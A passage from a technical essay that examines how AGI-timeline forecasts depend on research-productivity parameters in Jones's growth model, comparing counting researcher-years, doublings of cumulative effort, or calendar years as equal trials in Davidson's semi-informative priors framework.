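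There is also no agreed measure of efficiency. For image recognition, Forethought cites one analysis in which training efficiency doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, and another in which it doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. With the same growth in research effort, using the 16-month figure instead of the 9-month one would cut r from 1.4 to about 0.8. Tadepalli arrived at 1.07 by pooling four estimates of efficiency growth, but the estimate closest to what he wanted to measure would have given 1.36 by itself. He notes that published estimates of efficiency growth differ by an order of magnitude.

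Efficiency also differs from capability. It measures how few resources a system needs to do something that an earlier system could already do, whereas the argument about AGI concerns what no system can do yet. The two are related, since a developer who needs less computation to train a given model can use the computation saved to train a better one. But Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a measure of software quality should weigh efficiency against capability, or one kind of efficiency against another.

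These problems could easily move r from one side of 1 to the other, which matters a great deal for predictions about AI systems that improve themselves. They matter much less for choosing what to count as one trial, because any positive value of r is compatible with φ being below 1.

### Is φ below 1 in AI?

The estimates of r alone are not enough to settle this. Values of 0.8 and 3.5 both imply a φ below 1. But this method would produce a φ below 1 even in a field where the true value was 1, because dividing one positive growth rate by another always gives a finite number. A better test, which Jones applied to national economies, is whether progress speeds up as the number of researchers rises.

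Staff numbers at leading AI companies have at least doubled each year recently. If φ and λ were both 1, the growth rate of efficiency would also have at least doubled each year. For example, if efficiency tripled in one year, it would rise at least 9-fold the next year and at least 81-fold the year after.

Nothing like this has happened. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Even the highest estimate they cite, which covers all stages of training, is 10-fold a year.

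So either φ is below 1 or λ is so low that extra researchers contribute very little. The test is less decisive for AI as a whole, because staff at a few companies are only part of the field and the total number of AI researchers grew more slowly. Still, the chess data suggest that λ is above zero, and the long records from chips and agriculture agree with the recent record from AI, so a φ below 1 is the best supported part of the premise.

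### Has φ stayed constant since 1956?

There is much less evidence on whether the rate is steady. The language-model and computer-vision data begin in 2012 and the chess data in 2013. Research on algorithmic progress goes back to 1985 for linear programming and to around 2000 for SAT solvers. None of these studies covers the first three decades of AI, when doubling cumulative effort required relatively few people.

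Even a longer record might not show whether φ has changed. An analyst would have to estimate φ separately for different periods, and Erdil and colleagues could not pin down a single value for the US economy from all 67 years of annual data. Analysts therefore usually assume that φ is constant when they fit the equation. Cunningham and colleagues instead allow the strength of each effect in their model to change over time, and they expect progress to come in spurts.

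Progress may come in spurts partly because some improvements run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can become only twice as fast. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Forethought adds that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of a fixed amount of hardware, although nobody knows how far away those limits are.

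New approaches work in the opposite direction. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues model such jumps as random events so that a single jump does not distort their estimate of φ. This is sensible for one chess engine. But deep learning, the use of large neural networks that learn from data, has changed what most AI researchers work on since about 2012, so it is less clear that a forecaster should treat it as a random event in the history of AI.

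A new approach can also make much of the earlier effort irrelevant. Suppose a field has accumulated 100,000 researcher-years when a new method appears, and only 1,000 of them are useful for it. The next 1,000 researcher-years double the relevant effort and may bring very rapid progress. But they raise the field's total by only 1%, so a forecaster who counts doublings across the whole field would record about one-seventieth of a doubling.

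Algorithms in general improve at very different rates. In an analysis that Forethought cites, nearly half of algorithm families had barely improved on large problems over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. If AI researchers moved from a slowly improving family to a fast one, r for the whole field would rise even if it stayed constant within each family.

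Computing power has probably also made later doublings larger by raising δ, the general productivity of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010. The number of transistors on a chip doubles only every two years. If research effort takes five years to double, computing power grows about 6-fold in that time at the slower rate and more than 1,000-fold at four-fold a year. Researchers would probably achieve more in the second case.

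The best evidence for a steady rate comes from chips. Transistor counts grew steadily for decades while manufacturing methods changed repeatedly, so a field can go through many technical changes without an obvious change in its overall pace. But a steady pace implies a constant φ only if research effort also grew steadily, and we can't tell that from the total increase in effort between 1971 and 2014. Language models have also improved fairly steadily, but that evidence has the same weakness and covers a much shorter period.

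Whether φ looks constant also depends on the scale used to measure technology. Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a scale on which steady exponential growth in research eventually produces steady exponential growth in technology. If a chess engine gains 100 Elo points and doubles its efficiency every year, this rule favours measuring efficiency, because the rating's percentage growth keeps shrinking. The choice is reasonable for estimating r, but it assumes the regularity that the argument for counting doublings needs to establish.

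Differences between fields suggest how much a changing φ could matter. If AI as a whole had moved from the chess engine's r of 0.83 to the 1.89 estimated for language models, a doubling of effort would have gone from multiplying software efficiency by 1.8 to multiplying it by 3.7. One recent doubling would then increase efficiency more than two early ones combined.

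## From steady progress to the chance of a breakthrough

In the growth model, the technology level A rises smoothly as researchers work. AGI is a single event, and Jones's equation doesn't specify the technology level at which it will happen. Davidson also assumes that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Equal percentage increases in cumulative effort R produce equal percentage increases in A, so each doubling of R also has the same chance of producing AGI.

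To make the premise exact, suppose that a very small proportional rise in A brings AGI with probability h times the size of the rise. The chance that AGI does not appear while A grows from A1 to A2 is then

(A1/A2)^h

Since A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), the chance of no AGI while cumulative effort grows from R1 to R2 is

(R1/R2)^(h/(1−φ))

Only the ratio of the two totals matters, so every doubling of R is equally likely to produce AGI. The value of φ changes only that probability. If each doubling of A has a 2.5% chance of producing AGI, each doubling of R has a 4.9% chance at φ = 0.5, 2.5% at φ = 0 and 1.3% at φ = −1.

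### Why equal percentages?

Davidson accepts that the premise is not trivial. One could assume that equal absolute gains in A, rather than equal percentage gains, have equal chances of producing AGI. He prefers percentages partly because he is deeply uncertain how hard AGI is. He thinks both the effort and the rise in technology it requires could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude.

Counting every researcher-year as an equal trial would not reflect that uncertainty. With one virtual success and B virtual failures, the chance of no AGI after R researcher-years is B/(B + R). The middle half of the probability lies between B/3 and 3B researcher-years, a factor of only nine. If cumulative effort grows by 11% a year, the field covers that range in about 21 years. A forecaster in 1956 would have given even odds that AGI would arrive within one particular 21-year period, while knowing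 almost nothing about how to build it. The notes to Open Philanthropy's original edition reject raw researcher-years for this reason.

This is a good argument against using raw researcher-years, but it doesn't show that each doubling has an equal chance. Many distributions spread probability over several orders of magnitude, and in some the chance per doubling rises or falls. The argument also makes the growth model unnecessary, because someone this uncertain about the required effort can spread probability over doublings directly, without any view about φ.

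The growth model matters for Davidson's other reason, which is that each 1% rise in technology seems to involve a similar amount of qualitative progress. It seems to him that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each successive 1%. They would if equal absolute gains had equal chances of producing a breakthrough, because each successive 1% is a larger absolute gain. He gives no count of breakthroughs to support his impression.

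Chess gives some support to treating each doubling as equal. Erdil and colleagues equate a doubling of a chess engine's efficiency with about 100 Elo points, and a player with a 100-point advantage scores about 64% against the weaker player at any level. Equal proportional gains in efficiency therefore bring equal gains in playing strength. But equal gains need not have equal chances of reaching a particular goal. Beating the world champion required a rating near the champion's, so a program 1,000 points behind could not do it by gaining 100 points.

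### A percentage of what?

The technology level has no natural units, so what "1% of A" means depends on the index used to measure it. Squaring the index is harmless, since equal percentage steps stay equal.

Other changes do affect the forecast. Suppose one forecaster measures chess engines by efficiency and another by Elo rating. Measured by efficiency, the rise from 1,000 to 2,000 Elo points and the rise from 2,000 to 3,000 are both ten doublings, so they contain the same number of trials. Measured by rating, the first rise is one doubling and the second is a 50% increase, or about 0.58 of a doubling. The two forecasters agree on every fact about the engines and both accept the equal-chance premise, but they disagree about how likely the later gains were to produce a breakthrough.

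Efficiency and the rating also cannot both follow a power law in research effort. If efficiency does, the rating rises by a fixed number of points per doubling of effort. Davidson's argument therefore needs a single index that follows a power law in effort and for which equal percentage gains are equally likely to bring AGI.

A forecaster can guarantee the power law by choosing an index that follows one. But then the model provides no evidence about AGI, because the forecaster has assumed what the argument was supposed to show, that equal proportional increases in effort have equal chances of producing AGI. If the forecaster chooses an index because its percentage steps seem equally significant, the power law becomes an empirical claim about that index. The measurements of software efficiency are relevant to that claim only if efficiency is the right index for AGI, which nobody has established.

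### How much effort AGI might take

The premise implies a distribution over the total effort that AGI requires. Suppose a forecaster knew that each doubling had a 5% chance, close to the initial figure of about 6% that Open Philanthropy's notes give for Davidson's central case. The chance of no AGI after n doublings would be 0.95^n. In terms of effort this is

(R/R0)^(−0.074)

which is a power law with a very small exponent. A millionfold rise in effort is about 20 doublings, and it leaves a 36% chance of no AGI.

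In Davidson's model the forecaster does not know p, the chance that a single doubling produces AGI. If the estimate of p starts at 5% with one virtual success, there are 19 virtual failures, and the chance of no AGI after n doublings is 19/(19 + n). This falls more slowly than 0.95^n, because a long run of failures is evidence that p is low.

| Rise in cumulative effort | Doublings | Chance of no AGI, known p of 5% | Chance of no AGI, unknown p starting at 5% |
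|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 10 | 60% | 66% |
| Millionfold | 20 | 36% | 49% |
| Billionfold | 30 | 22% | 39% |
| Trillionfold | 40 | 13% | 32% |

With p unknown, there is a 25% chance that AGI takes more than 57 doublings of cumulative research effort. Starting from 1,000 researcher-years, 57 doublings would require more work than ten billion people could do in ten billion years, so in practice the forecaster is giving at least a 25% chance that human researchers will never build AGI.

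Davidson supposes that the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. If each doubling of cumulative research effort counts as one trial, the chance of no AGI is 58% after 600 years of effort and still 41% after 1.2 million years. With calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, it would be about 0.02% after 1.2 million years. He considers the longer tail convenient for anyone who thinks calendar-year trials leave too little probability for very late dates. His central forecast also sets aside 10% for AGI being impossible, although the longer tail already accounts for much of that possibility.

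Uncertainty about p can also make doublings equal, without any premise about technology, but only with a much higher chance per doubling than Davidson accepts. He finds in simulations that, after enough failures, all his distributions approach a power law whose exponent is the number of virtual successes. If researcher-years are the trials and there is one virtual success, each further doubling of effort eventually has a 50% chance of producing AGI. With half a virtual success, the chance is 29%. A 5% chance would require 0.074 virtual successes, far below the range of 0.5 to 1 that he thinks reasonable.

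### What an end-point changes

A log-uniform distribution is a natural choice for a forecaster who believes that AGI will almost certainly exist by the time some input reaches a certain level. At the outset, it gives every doubling of that input between a start-point and an end-point the same probability of producing AGI. As doublings pass without AGI, the probability is spread over fewer remaining doublings, so the next one becomes more likely to produce it.

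If the end-point is 20 doublings away, the chance that the next doubling succeeds after n failures is 1/(20 − n). If the chance of success per doubling, p, is known to be 5%, it stays at 1/20. If p is unknown and its estimate starts at 5%, the chance is 1/(20 + n).

| Doublings that have failed | Log-uniform | Known p | Unknown p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 2.9% |
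| 19 | 100% | 5% | 2.6% |

All three forecasters begin with the same estimate and see the same failures. They differ only in whether they take failure as a sign that AGI is near, a sign that it is far away, or no sign at all.

Davidson applies a log-uniform distribution to the computation used to develop AI systems. It starts at 10^21 operations, roughly enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and ends at 10^41, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution. He leaves a 20% chance that AGI needs more than that, so each of the 20 orders of magnitude between them has a 4% chance. AI developers had passed 2.7 of these by 2020 without reaching AGI, which raises the chance for each of the rest to about 4.5%. If developers covered another 3.3 by 2036, the chance of AGI by then would be 15%.

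Davidson's usual distributions handle an end-point poorly because their tails are so long. Suppose that AGI needs at least 10^20 operations and that a forecaster is 90% sure it needs no more than 10^40. To leave only 10% beyond the end-point, a distribution with one virtual success has to put more than half the probability below 10^23. He therefore recommends the log-uniform distribution in such cases. Research effort has no obvious equivalent of the evolution estimate, so the case for a rising chance per doubling is weaker for research effort. But a forecaster who rejects the very long tail in the earlier table needs an end-point, even a vague one.

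### Thresholds, searches and races

The equal-chance premise assumes AGI could appear at any level of technology. But AGI may instead appear as soon as A reaches some fixed, unknown threshold. Steps that end below the threshold would then have no chance of producing AGI, and the step that reaches it would be certain to succeed. A figure of 5% per doubling would describe the forecaster's ignorance about where the threshold lies, and each failed doubling would rule out some of the lower possible thresholds.

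The same distributions can describe either a chance breakthrough or steady progress toward an unknown threshold. Assuming a threshold makes the premise easier to accept, since AGI no longer needs to have had a real 5% chance in the 1950s. It also removes any physical reason for the chances to be equal across doublings. The chances then depend on how the forecaster spreads belief over possible thresholds, which the growth model doesn't help determine.

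Search models offer a possible mechanism. In economist Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, researchers draw techniques at random and keep one only if it beats the best so far. Kortum used the model to explain why patenting had stayed roughly flat while research effort grew. In a simple version, each researcher-year produces one draw from an unchanging distribution. The latest of K draws is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1/K chance of being the best. Researchers can therefore expect about 0.69 new records between draws 1,000 and 2,000, and the same number between draws 1 million and 2 million.

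If the quality of ideas follows a power law, each record also improves on the last by the same percentage on average. The quality of the best technique then grows as a power of total effort, as in Jones's model. So if every record had an equal chance of being AGI, every doubling of effort would have an equal chance of producing it. This is probably the best available mechanism for Davidson's premise.

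The same model can also count against treating doublings as equal trials. AGI has a fixed definition, so it is natural to model it as the first draw above a fixed bar. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of clearing the bar, the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 draws has a 0.1% chance of success, while the doubling from 1 million to 2 million has a 63% chance. In this case, each researcher-year is an equal trial. Doublings look roughly equal only to a forecaster who has no idea how high the bar is and spreads belief about the number of draws needed over many orders of magnitude.

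Standard economic models of patent races make the even simpler assumption that a firm's chance of making a discovery this year depends only on how much research it does this year. The firm neither learns from past failures nor is discouraged by them. If the chance is also proportional to the number of researchers, every researcher-year has the same chance of success, whenever it occurs. This assumption is convenient for studying competition between firms, but it describes AI poorly because it implies that researchers in 2020 gained nothing from the previous 64 years of work.

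### When early attempts have no chance

Critics of repeated-trial models argue that an invention's chance of success rises over time. Early attempts have almost no chance, later ones have slightly more, and success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. For example, ancient Greek inventors could have worked on the electric light for centuries without success. Humphry Davy made metal glow with an electric current in the early 1800s, inventors were patenting incandescent lamps by the 1840s, and Thomas Edison had a practical one around 1880. Edison's team tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, which did resemble a run of independent trials, but that search occupied only a short period near the end of the lamp's development.

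The chance of AGI also depends on how many steps remain. If AGI needs three breakthroughs and researchers achieve one, the chance of AGI in the next doubling should rise sharply. Under Davidson's rule it falls slightly, because the research that produced the breakthrough counts only as another failure to produce AGI.

One of Davidson's replies is that a forecaster who thinks AI had no chance in its first ten years can start counting in 1966. He admits this is not fully satisfactory, since the chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in a single year.

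He also replaces the single goal with several. In his conjunctive model, researchers must achieve independent goals, such as human-level vision, language and planning, in any order. Each goal has its own unknown chance of success per trial, and the probability of AGI by a given date is the probability that researchers have achieved all of them by then.

With two goals and calendar-year trials, for instance, he gives each goal a first-trial probability of 1/100. Each goal then has about a 50% chance of being achieved within 100 years, so AGI, which requires both, has about a 25% chance. His single-goal model gives the same 100-year chance with a first-trial probability of 1/300. With two goals, the chance of AGI in the first year drops from 1 in 300 to 1 in 10,000, so the chance in later years must be higher to reach the same total. The chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020,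 rises from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100.

To apply the same approach to doublings, suppose AGI requires two independent goals, with chances set so that AGI is 34% likely within the first ten doublings. That matches a single goal with a 5% chance in the first doubling. With two goals, the chance of AGI in the first doubling is 1.6%. It rises to 4.7% after five failed doublings, then falls to 4.2% after ten and 3.0% after twenty. Early doublings are clearly not equal trials in this case, but later ones come closer.

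These results assume that the forecaster knows only that at least one goal remains. Knowing that several remain can greatly reduce the near-term chance, as in the earlier example of three unfinished tasks, but only if the goals are independent. Independence would mean that achieving 997 goals out of 1,000 did not raise the estimate for the last three at all, which is hard to believe.

When the goals must be achieved in order, the chance of AGI stays low for longer. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's edition, it is implausible that the need for several steps could keep the chance low for more than 60 years. This judgement depends on how many steps a forecaster could reasonably have expected in 1956. Someone who expected hundreds would have had good reason to give AGI almost no chance in the early decades.

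### How much the shape matters

In his last reply, Davidson drops the trials altogether and treats his distributions as direct statements of belief about how much effort AGI requires. He argues that any other reasonable distribution would change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. This comparison holds fixed how hard AGI seemed at the outset, how strongly failures should count against it, and how quickly inputs will grow. A different distribution could then change the result substantially only by making AGI unusually likely or unlikely to arrive between 2020 and 2036, and he sees no reason to single out those years.

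He checks this by comparing his usual calendar-year distribution with one that gives every year the same probability from the standpoint of 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.3%. With 1/100, it rises from 8.9% to 16%, which is close to his limit. He does not consider the argument conclusive, and he lists about a dozen other distributions that he examined only briefly or not at all.

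We can also check the claim for doublings. The distributions below all give a 34% chance of AGI within the first ten doublings, so AGI looks equally hard at the start under each one.

| Distribution | AGI in the next two doublings, after 10 failures | AGI in the next two doublings, after 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown p | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Two independent goals, each with unknown p | 8.1% | 5.9% |
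| Known p | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Log-uniform, ending at 29 doublings | 10.5% | 22% |

After ten failures, the highest figure is about 1.6 times the lowest, so Davidson's claim holds. This is the relevant column for his forecast because cumulative AI research effort would have doubled roughly ten times by 2020 if it had grown by 11% a year since 1956. After twenty failures, the highest figure is more than four times the lowest, so the choice of distribution matters much more for forecasts that extend many doublings ahead.

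A forecaster who cannot choose between distributions can use several at once. Davidson recommends giving each an initial weight and, as failures accumulate, moving weight towards the distributions under which those failures were more likely. Suppose the unknown-p and log-uniform distributions in the table start with equal weights. After ten failures the weights are still equal, and the chance of AGI in the next two doublings is 8.5%. After twenty, the unknown-p distribution has 61% of the weight, but the combined chance has risen to 11.6% because the log-uniform distribution is now close to its end-point.

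## Which parameter values make which unit consistent

The case for counting doublings of cumulative effort assumes that φ is below 1 and that equal percentage gains in technology have equal chances of producing AGI. A forecaster who changes either assumption should usually count something else. Davidson discusses a few alternatives in an appendix. He gives no general formula, but one can be derived from Jones's equation with a little algebra.

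### One formula for every case

Let θ describe how the chance of AGI builds up as the technology level A rises. At θ = 0, equal percentage gains in A have equal chances of producing AGI. At θ = 1, equal absolute gains do. Other values are possible too, and in general a small rise in A brings AGI with probability

h × A^(θ−1) × (rise in A)

where h is a constant. In Jones's equation, L researchers raise A by δ × L^λ × A^φ per year. Substituting this for the rise in A gives the chance of AGI per year, as long as that chance is small:

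h × δ × L^λ × A^(θ+φ−1)

With λ = 1, each researcher's yearly chance of producing AGI is h × δ × A^(θ+φ−1). This chance stays the same as technology advances only if θ + φ = 1. If the sum is lower, a later researcher-year is less likely to produce AGI than an earlier one, and if the sum is higher, it is more likely to.

Counting trials over a long period means adding up these small chances. When φ is below 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). The chance that accumulates as cumulative effort grows from R1 to R2 is then proportional to

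(R2^q − R1^q) / q, where q = θ/(1−φ)

As q approaches 0, this expression becomes log(R2/R1). Equal trials add equal amounts of accumulated chance, so each trial is a doubling of R when q = 0 and a researcher-year when q = 1.

The value of q doesn't depend on how one measures technology. If a forecaster replaces an index with its square, θ and 1−φ both halve, so their ratio stays the same. Because θ changes with the index, "equal chances per absolute gain" has no definite meaning until the forecaster chooses one. Tadepalli similarly finds that the data can identify only ratios of parameters in his own model.

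The table gives the main cases. S is the number of researcher-years worked since counting began, and t is the number of calendar years.

| λ | θ | φ | Accumulated chance grows with | Equal trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Below 1 | log R | Doublings of R |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | S | Researcher-years |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | S | Researcher-years |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | R² | Neither: each researcher-year counts for more than the last |
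| 1 | 1 | −1 | √R | Neither: researcher-years count for less and less, doublings for more and more |
| 1 | 0 | Above 1 | −log(1 − S/S*) | Halvings of the effort left before A becomes infinite, at S = S* |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 | Below 1 | log of the running total of L^λ | Doublings of that total |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | t | Calendar years |
| 0 | 0 | Below 1 | log(t + t0) | Doublings of the field's age plus a starting allowance, t0 |

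### When each researcher-year is an equal trial

If θ is 0 and φ is 1, as in the growth models of the early 1990s, each researcher raises technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced the field is. A thousand researcher-years would have had the same chance of producing AGI in 1960 as in 2020, so the forecaster should count researcher-years and does not need to estimate the starting effort.

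The size of the field also matters more at φ = 1. A field of 2,000 researchers then carries out twice as many trials each year as a field of 1,000. When φ is below 1 and both fields have long been growing at the same rate, the larger one has also accumulated twice as much effort, so both double their totals equally often and carry out the same number of trials each year. Jones similarly distinguishes strong scale effects, in which a larger population raises an economy's growth rate, from weak ones, in which it raises only the level of income.

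Davidson rejects φ = 1 because no evidence supports it and it would have to hold exactly. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) agree that the early growth models rest on a knife-edge assumption of this kind, but argue that innovation can sustain growth under more general conditions, in which the returns to producing knowledge can be decreasing, increasing, or alternating between the two. If the returns in AI alternated, researcher-years would lose value in some periods and gain it in others, and no single unit would fit the whole history of the field.

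Researcher-years are also equal trials if θ is 1 and φ is exactly 0. Each researcher then adds the same absolute amount to A every year, and equal amounts have equal chances of producing AGI. At φ = 0.5, a researcher-year adds twice as much to A once R has doubled, and at φ = −1 it adds about 71% as much. Davidson remarks that a premise of equal chances per absolute gain would support counting researcher-years, but he requires only that φ be below 1, which is not enough. His objection that φ = 1 would have to hold exactly applies equally to φ = 0.

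With λ = 1, the returns to research r equal 1/(1−φ), so at θ = 1 the exponent q is simply r, and estimates of r from software are relevant to the choice of unit. A forecaster might measure AI by software efficiency and think that equal absolute gains in efficiency are equally likely to produce AGI. Each doubling of effort would then have 1.8 times the chance of the one before it with the chess-engine estimate of r, and 3.7 times with the language-model estimate. With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, researcher-years are nearly equal trials. The exact value of φ doesn't affect the unit at θ = 0, but it matters a great deal to anyone who rejects θ = 0.

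### How exact θ has to be

Counting doublings is consistent with any φ below 1, but only if θ is exactly 0. Davidson's objection to exact equalities therefore also applies to his own premise.

Even small departures of q from zero compound over many doublings. After ten doublings, roughly the number that AI research would have completed by 2020 at 11% annual growth, the next doubling has 2^(10q) times the chance of the first. This is a factor of 2 at q = 0.1, 4 at q = 0.2 and 32 at q = 0.5. The table shows the effect on a forecast that uses one virtual success and begins with a 34% chance of AGI within the first ten doublings.

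| q | AGI within the next two doublings, after ten have failed |
|---|---|
| 0 (doublings) | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 (researcher-years) | 51% |

Davidson's main evidence for θ = 0 is his impression that the number of impressive breakthroughs per 1% rise in technology has not increased. With φ = 0 and θ = 1, that number would have grown about a thousandfold over ten doublings, which an informal impression is probably enough to rule out. With θ = 0.2, it would have grown only fourfold. Nobody has counted breakthroughs carefully enough to exclude a fourfold increase, which would double the forecast.

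### How raw counting turns into log counting

Counting by doublings can give nearly the same result as counting by researcher-years. At θ = 0 with φ below 1, the chance accumulated since the start is proportional to log(1 + S/R0), where R0 is the starting effort. While S is small compared with R0, this is close to S/R0, so every researcher-year adds about the same chance. By the time S equals R0, a new researcher-year adds half as much as one did at the start. Once S is much larger than R0, each doubling of S adds about the same chance.

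The following table shows how much each thousand researcher-years adds to the natural logarithm of R. A doubling adds 0.69.

| R0 | First thousand | Second thousand | Tenth thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0091 |

With a starting effort of 10,000 researcher-years, the second thousand added counts for 91% as much as the first, so a forecaster could count researcher-years instead of doublings without much error. With a starting effort of 100, the second thousand counts for only 27% as much.

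*Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Groth, Koch and Steger, 2006) solves Jones's model for a population that has stopped growing and finds that technology follows the same curve, A(0) × (1 + μt)^(1/(1−φ)), where μ is a constant. With a fixed number of researchers, μt equals S/R0. Progress on this path slows down but continues, whereas some economists had assumed that development would stop without population growth. At φ = 0, technology gains the same absolute amount every year, and as φ approaches 1, the path approaches exponential growth.

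This limit connects the two ways of counting because R0, the starting effort, also depends on φ. With ten researchers at the start and initial technology growth of 10% a year, R0 is 100 at φ = 0, 1,000 at φ = 0.9 and 10,000 at φ = 0.99. As φ approaches 1, R0 grows without bound, and so does the stretch over which researcher-years count almost equally.

So φ does not have to be exactly 1 for researcher-years to work as a unit in a field's early decades, but AI is well past that stage. Davidson cites a count of 22,400 published AI researchers in 2019 and supposes there were ten in 1956. Steady growth between these figures would give about 180,000 researcher-years. For the last researcher-year to count at least 90% as much as the first, R0 would have to exceed 1.6 million. If technology initially grew by 10% a year, φ would then have to be above 0.9999. For AI, therefore, Davidson is right in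 practice that φ would have to be almost exactly 1.

### When φ is above 1

If φ is above 1, each researcher-year raises technology by a larger percentage than the last, so each counts for more even at θ = 0. The technology level then becomes infinite after a finite amount of effort, S* = L₀ / ((φ−1)g₀), where L₀ is the initial number of researchers and g₀ is the initial growth rate of technology.

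Each equal trial halves the effort that remains before the limit, S*. If S* is 1,000 researcher-years, the first trial takes 500, the second 250 and the third 125. Infinitely many trials fit before the limit, so if each had any fixed chance of success, however small, AGI would be certain to arrive before effort reached S*.

AI's history rules out φ above 1 as a permanent condition. With ten researchers in 1956, initial technology growth of 10% a year and φ = 1.1, the limit on cumulative research, S*, is 1,000 researcher-years. A workforce growing at 13% a year would have reached it in about 1977. With initial technology growth of only 1% a year, the limit is 10,000 researcher-years, which the same workforce would have reached in the mid-1990s. Groth and colleagues accept such explosive growth only as a description of temporary phases, because it leads to infinite output in finite time.

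The conditions φ > 1 and r > 1 are different but easy to confuse. With λ = 1, r is above 1 whenever φ is between 0 and 1, and doublings are then still the right unit at θ = 0.

### Crowding and calendar time

When researchers duplicate some of each other's work (λ below 1), the running total of L^λ replaces cumulative researcher-years. At λ = 0.5, a year with 10,000 researchers adds only ten times as much as a year with 100, and each extra person adds only half as much as the average person already in the field. According to Jones, individual researchers do not consider this duplication.

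With crowding, work again counts for more when it is spread over time. At λ = 0.5, ten people working for a century add ten times as much to the running total as a thousand people working for one year.

In a footnote, Davidson says that including crowding would not change his results. His forecast depends on how fast AI advances compared with a typical research field, and crowding slows both in the same way. Suppose AI's workforce grows by 11% a year and a typical field's by 4.3%. At λ = 0.5, the running totals grow about half as fast as the workforces, but AI's total still grows about 2.6 times as fast as the typical field's.

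That reasoning holds only while both fields grow steadily. Consider a field of 1,000 researchers that has long been growing by 10% a year and suddenly expands to 4,000. With λ = 1, the next year of work raises the running total by 40% instead of 10%, which is 3.5 times as many trials as a year of steady growth would add. With λ = 0.5, it raises the total by 10% instead of 5%, or about twice as many trials. A forecaster who ignores crowding will overestimate the effect of a hiring surge.

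At λ = 0, extra researchers don't speed up progress, which depends only on time. If φ = 1, technology then grows by the same percentage every year, so each calendar year is an equal trial. The reason for counting years here differs from the one that applies when a growing workforce doubles cumulative effort at regular intervals.

If φ is below 1, progress slows as the field gets older, and each equal trial is a doubling of the sum of the field's age and a starting allowance. With φ = 0 and initial growth of 10% a year, the allowance is ten years. Counting from 1956, the first four doublings would end in 1966, 1986, 2026 and 2106. A forecaster who believed this would expect very few trials in the coming decades, however many people joined the field.

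A smooth record of progress cannot by itself rule out λ = 0. Groth and colleagues fitted a formula that uses only the passage of time, with no measure of research effort, to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War, and it fitted remarkably well. The chess-engine data give a better reason to reject λ = 0 for AI, because they show a statistically significant effect of research effort.

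### Davidson's three definitions

Davidson modelled three ways of counting research effort:

- **Raw researcher-years:** each year of work by one person is a trial. This definition has no diminishing returns.
- **Yearly workforce:** the number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers that year. Extra people bring diminishing returns within a year, but research never gets harder from one year to the next.
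- **Cumulative effort:** each 1% rise in total researcher-years is a trial. Returns diminish both within and between years.

If the workforce grows exponentially, the number of trials per year grows exponentially under the raw definition, grows linearly under the yearly definition and stays constant under the cumulative one. The table compares the chance of AGI in a given year under each definition if it has not been achieved earlier. The calculations use ten researchers at the start, 11% annual growth and one virtual success, and each definition gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years.

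| Year of research | Raw researcher-years | Yearly workforce | Cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.33% |
| 65 | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.27% |
| 101 | 2.7% | 0.42% | 0.25% |
| 201 | 9.9% | 0.48% | 0.20% |
| 1,001 | 9.9% | 0.19% | 0.08% |

The raw definition sometimes makes AGI look further away. In year 65 (2021), it gives less than a third of the chance that the cumulative definition gives. Its figures rise steeply towards year 100 and then stay high.

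Davidson rejects raw researcher-years for three reasons. They fit Jones's model only under assumptions Davidson finds implausible. They also concentrate the probability of AGI in a narrow peak. And under this unit, the chance of success in the next year never falls while the workforce keeps growing, even after a million years of failure.

The last of these reasons is the weakest, and the narrow peak is a more serious problem. With 11% growth, each year's work adds 11% to everything done before, so a yearly chance of about 10% is not absurd for someone who thinks research never gets harder. The result seems unreasonable mainly because research does get harder, which is already the reason for putting φ below 1.

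He finds the results of the yearly definition plausible but sees no simple connection between it and Jones's model. The two connect if θ is 0, φ is 1, and yearly progress rises with log L instead of L^λ. But then the yearly definition depends on φ = 1, as the raw definition does. It also implies that a single researcher has no chance of making progress, since the logarithm of 1 is zero.

A forecaster who is unsure could give some weight to each definition, which Davidson suggests as a way to use raw researcher-years without the forecast staying permanently optimistic. Under the assumptions in the table, the raw definition gives a 99% chance of no AGI in the first 64 years, and the cumulative definition gives 82%. If each started with half the weight, the failures up to 2020 would at first raise the raw definition's weight to 55%. Its weight would fall back to half after 100 years of failure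 and to about 2% after 150.

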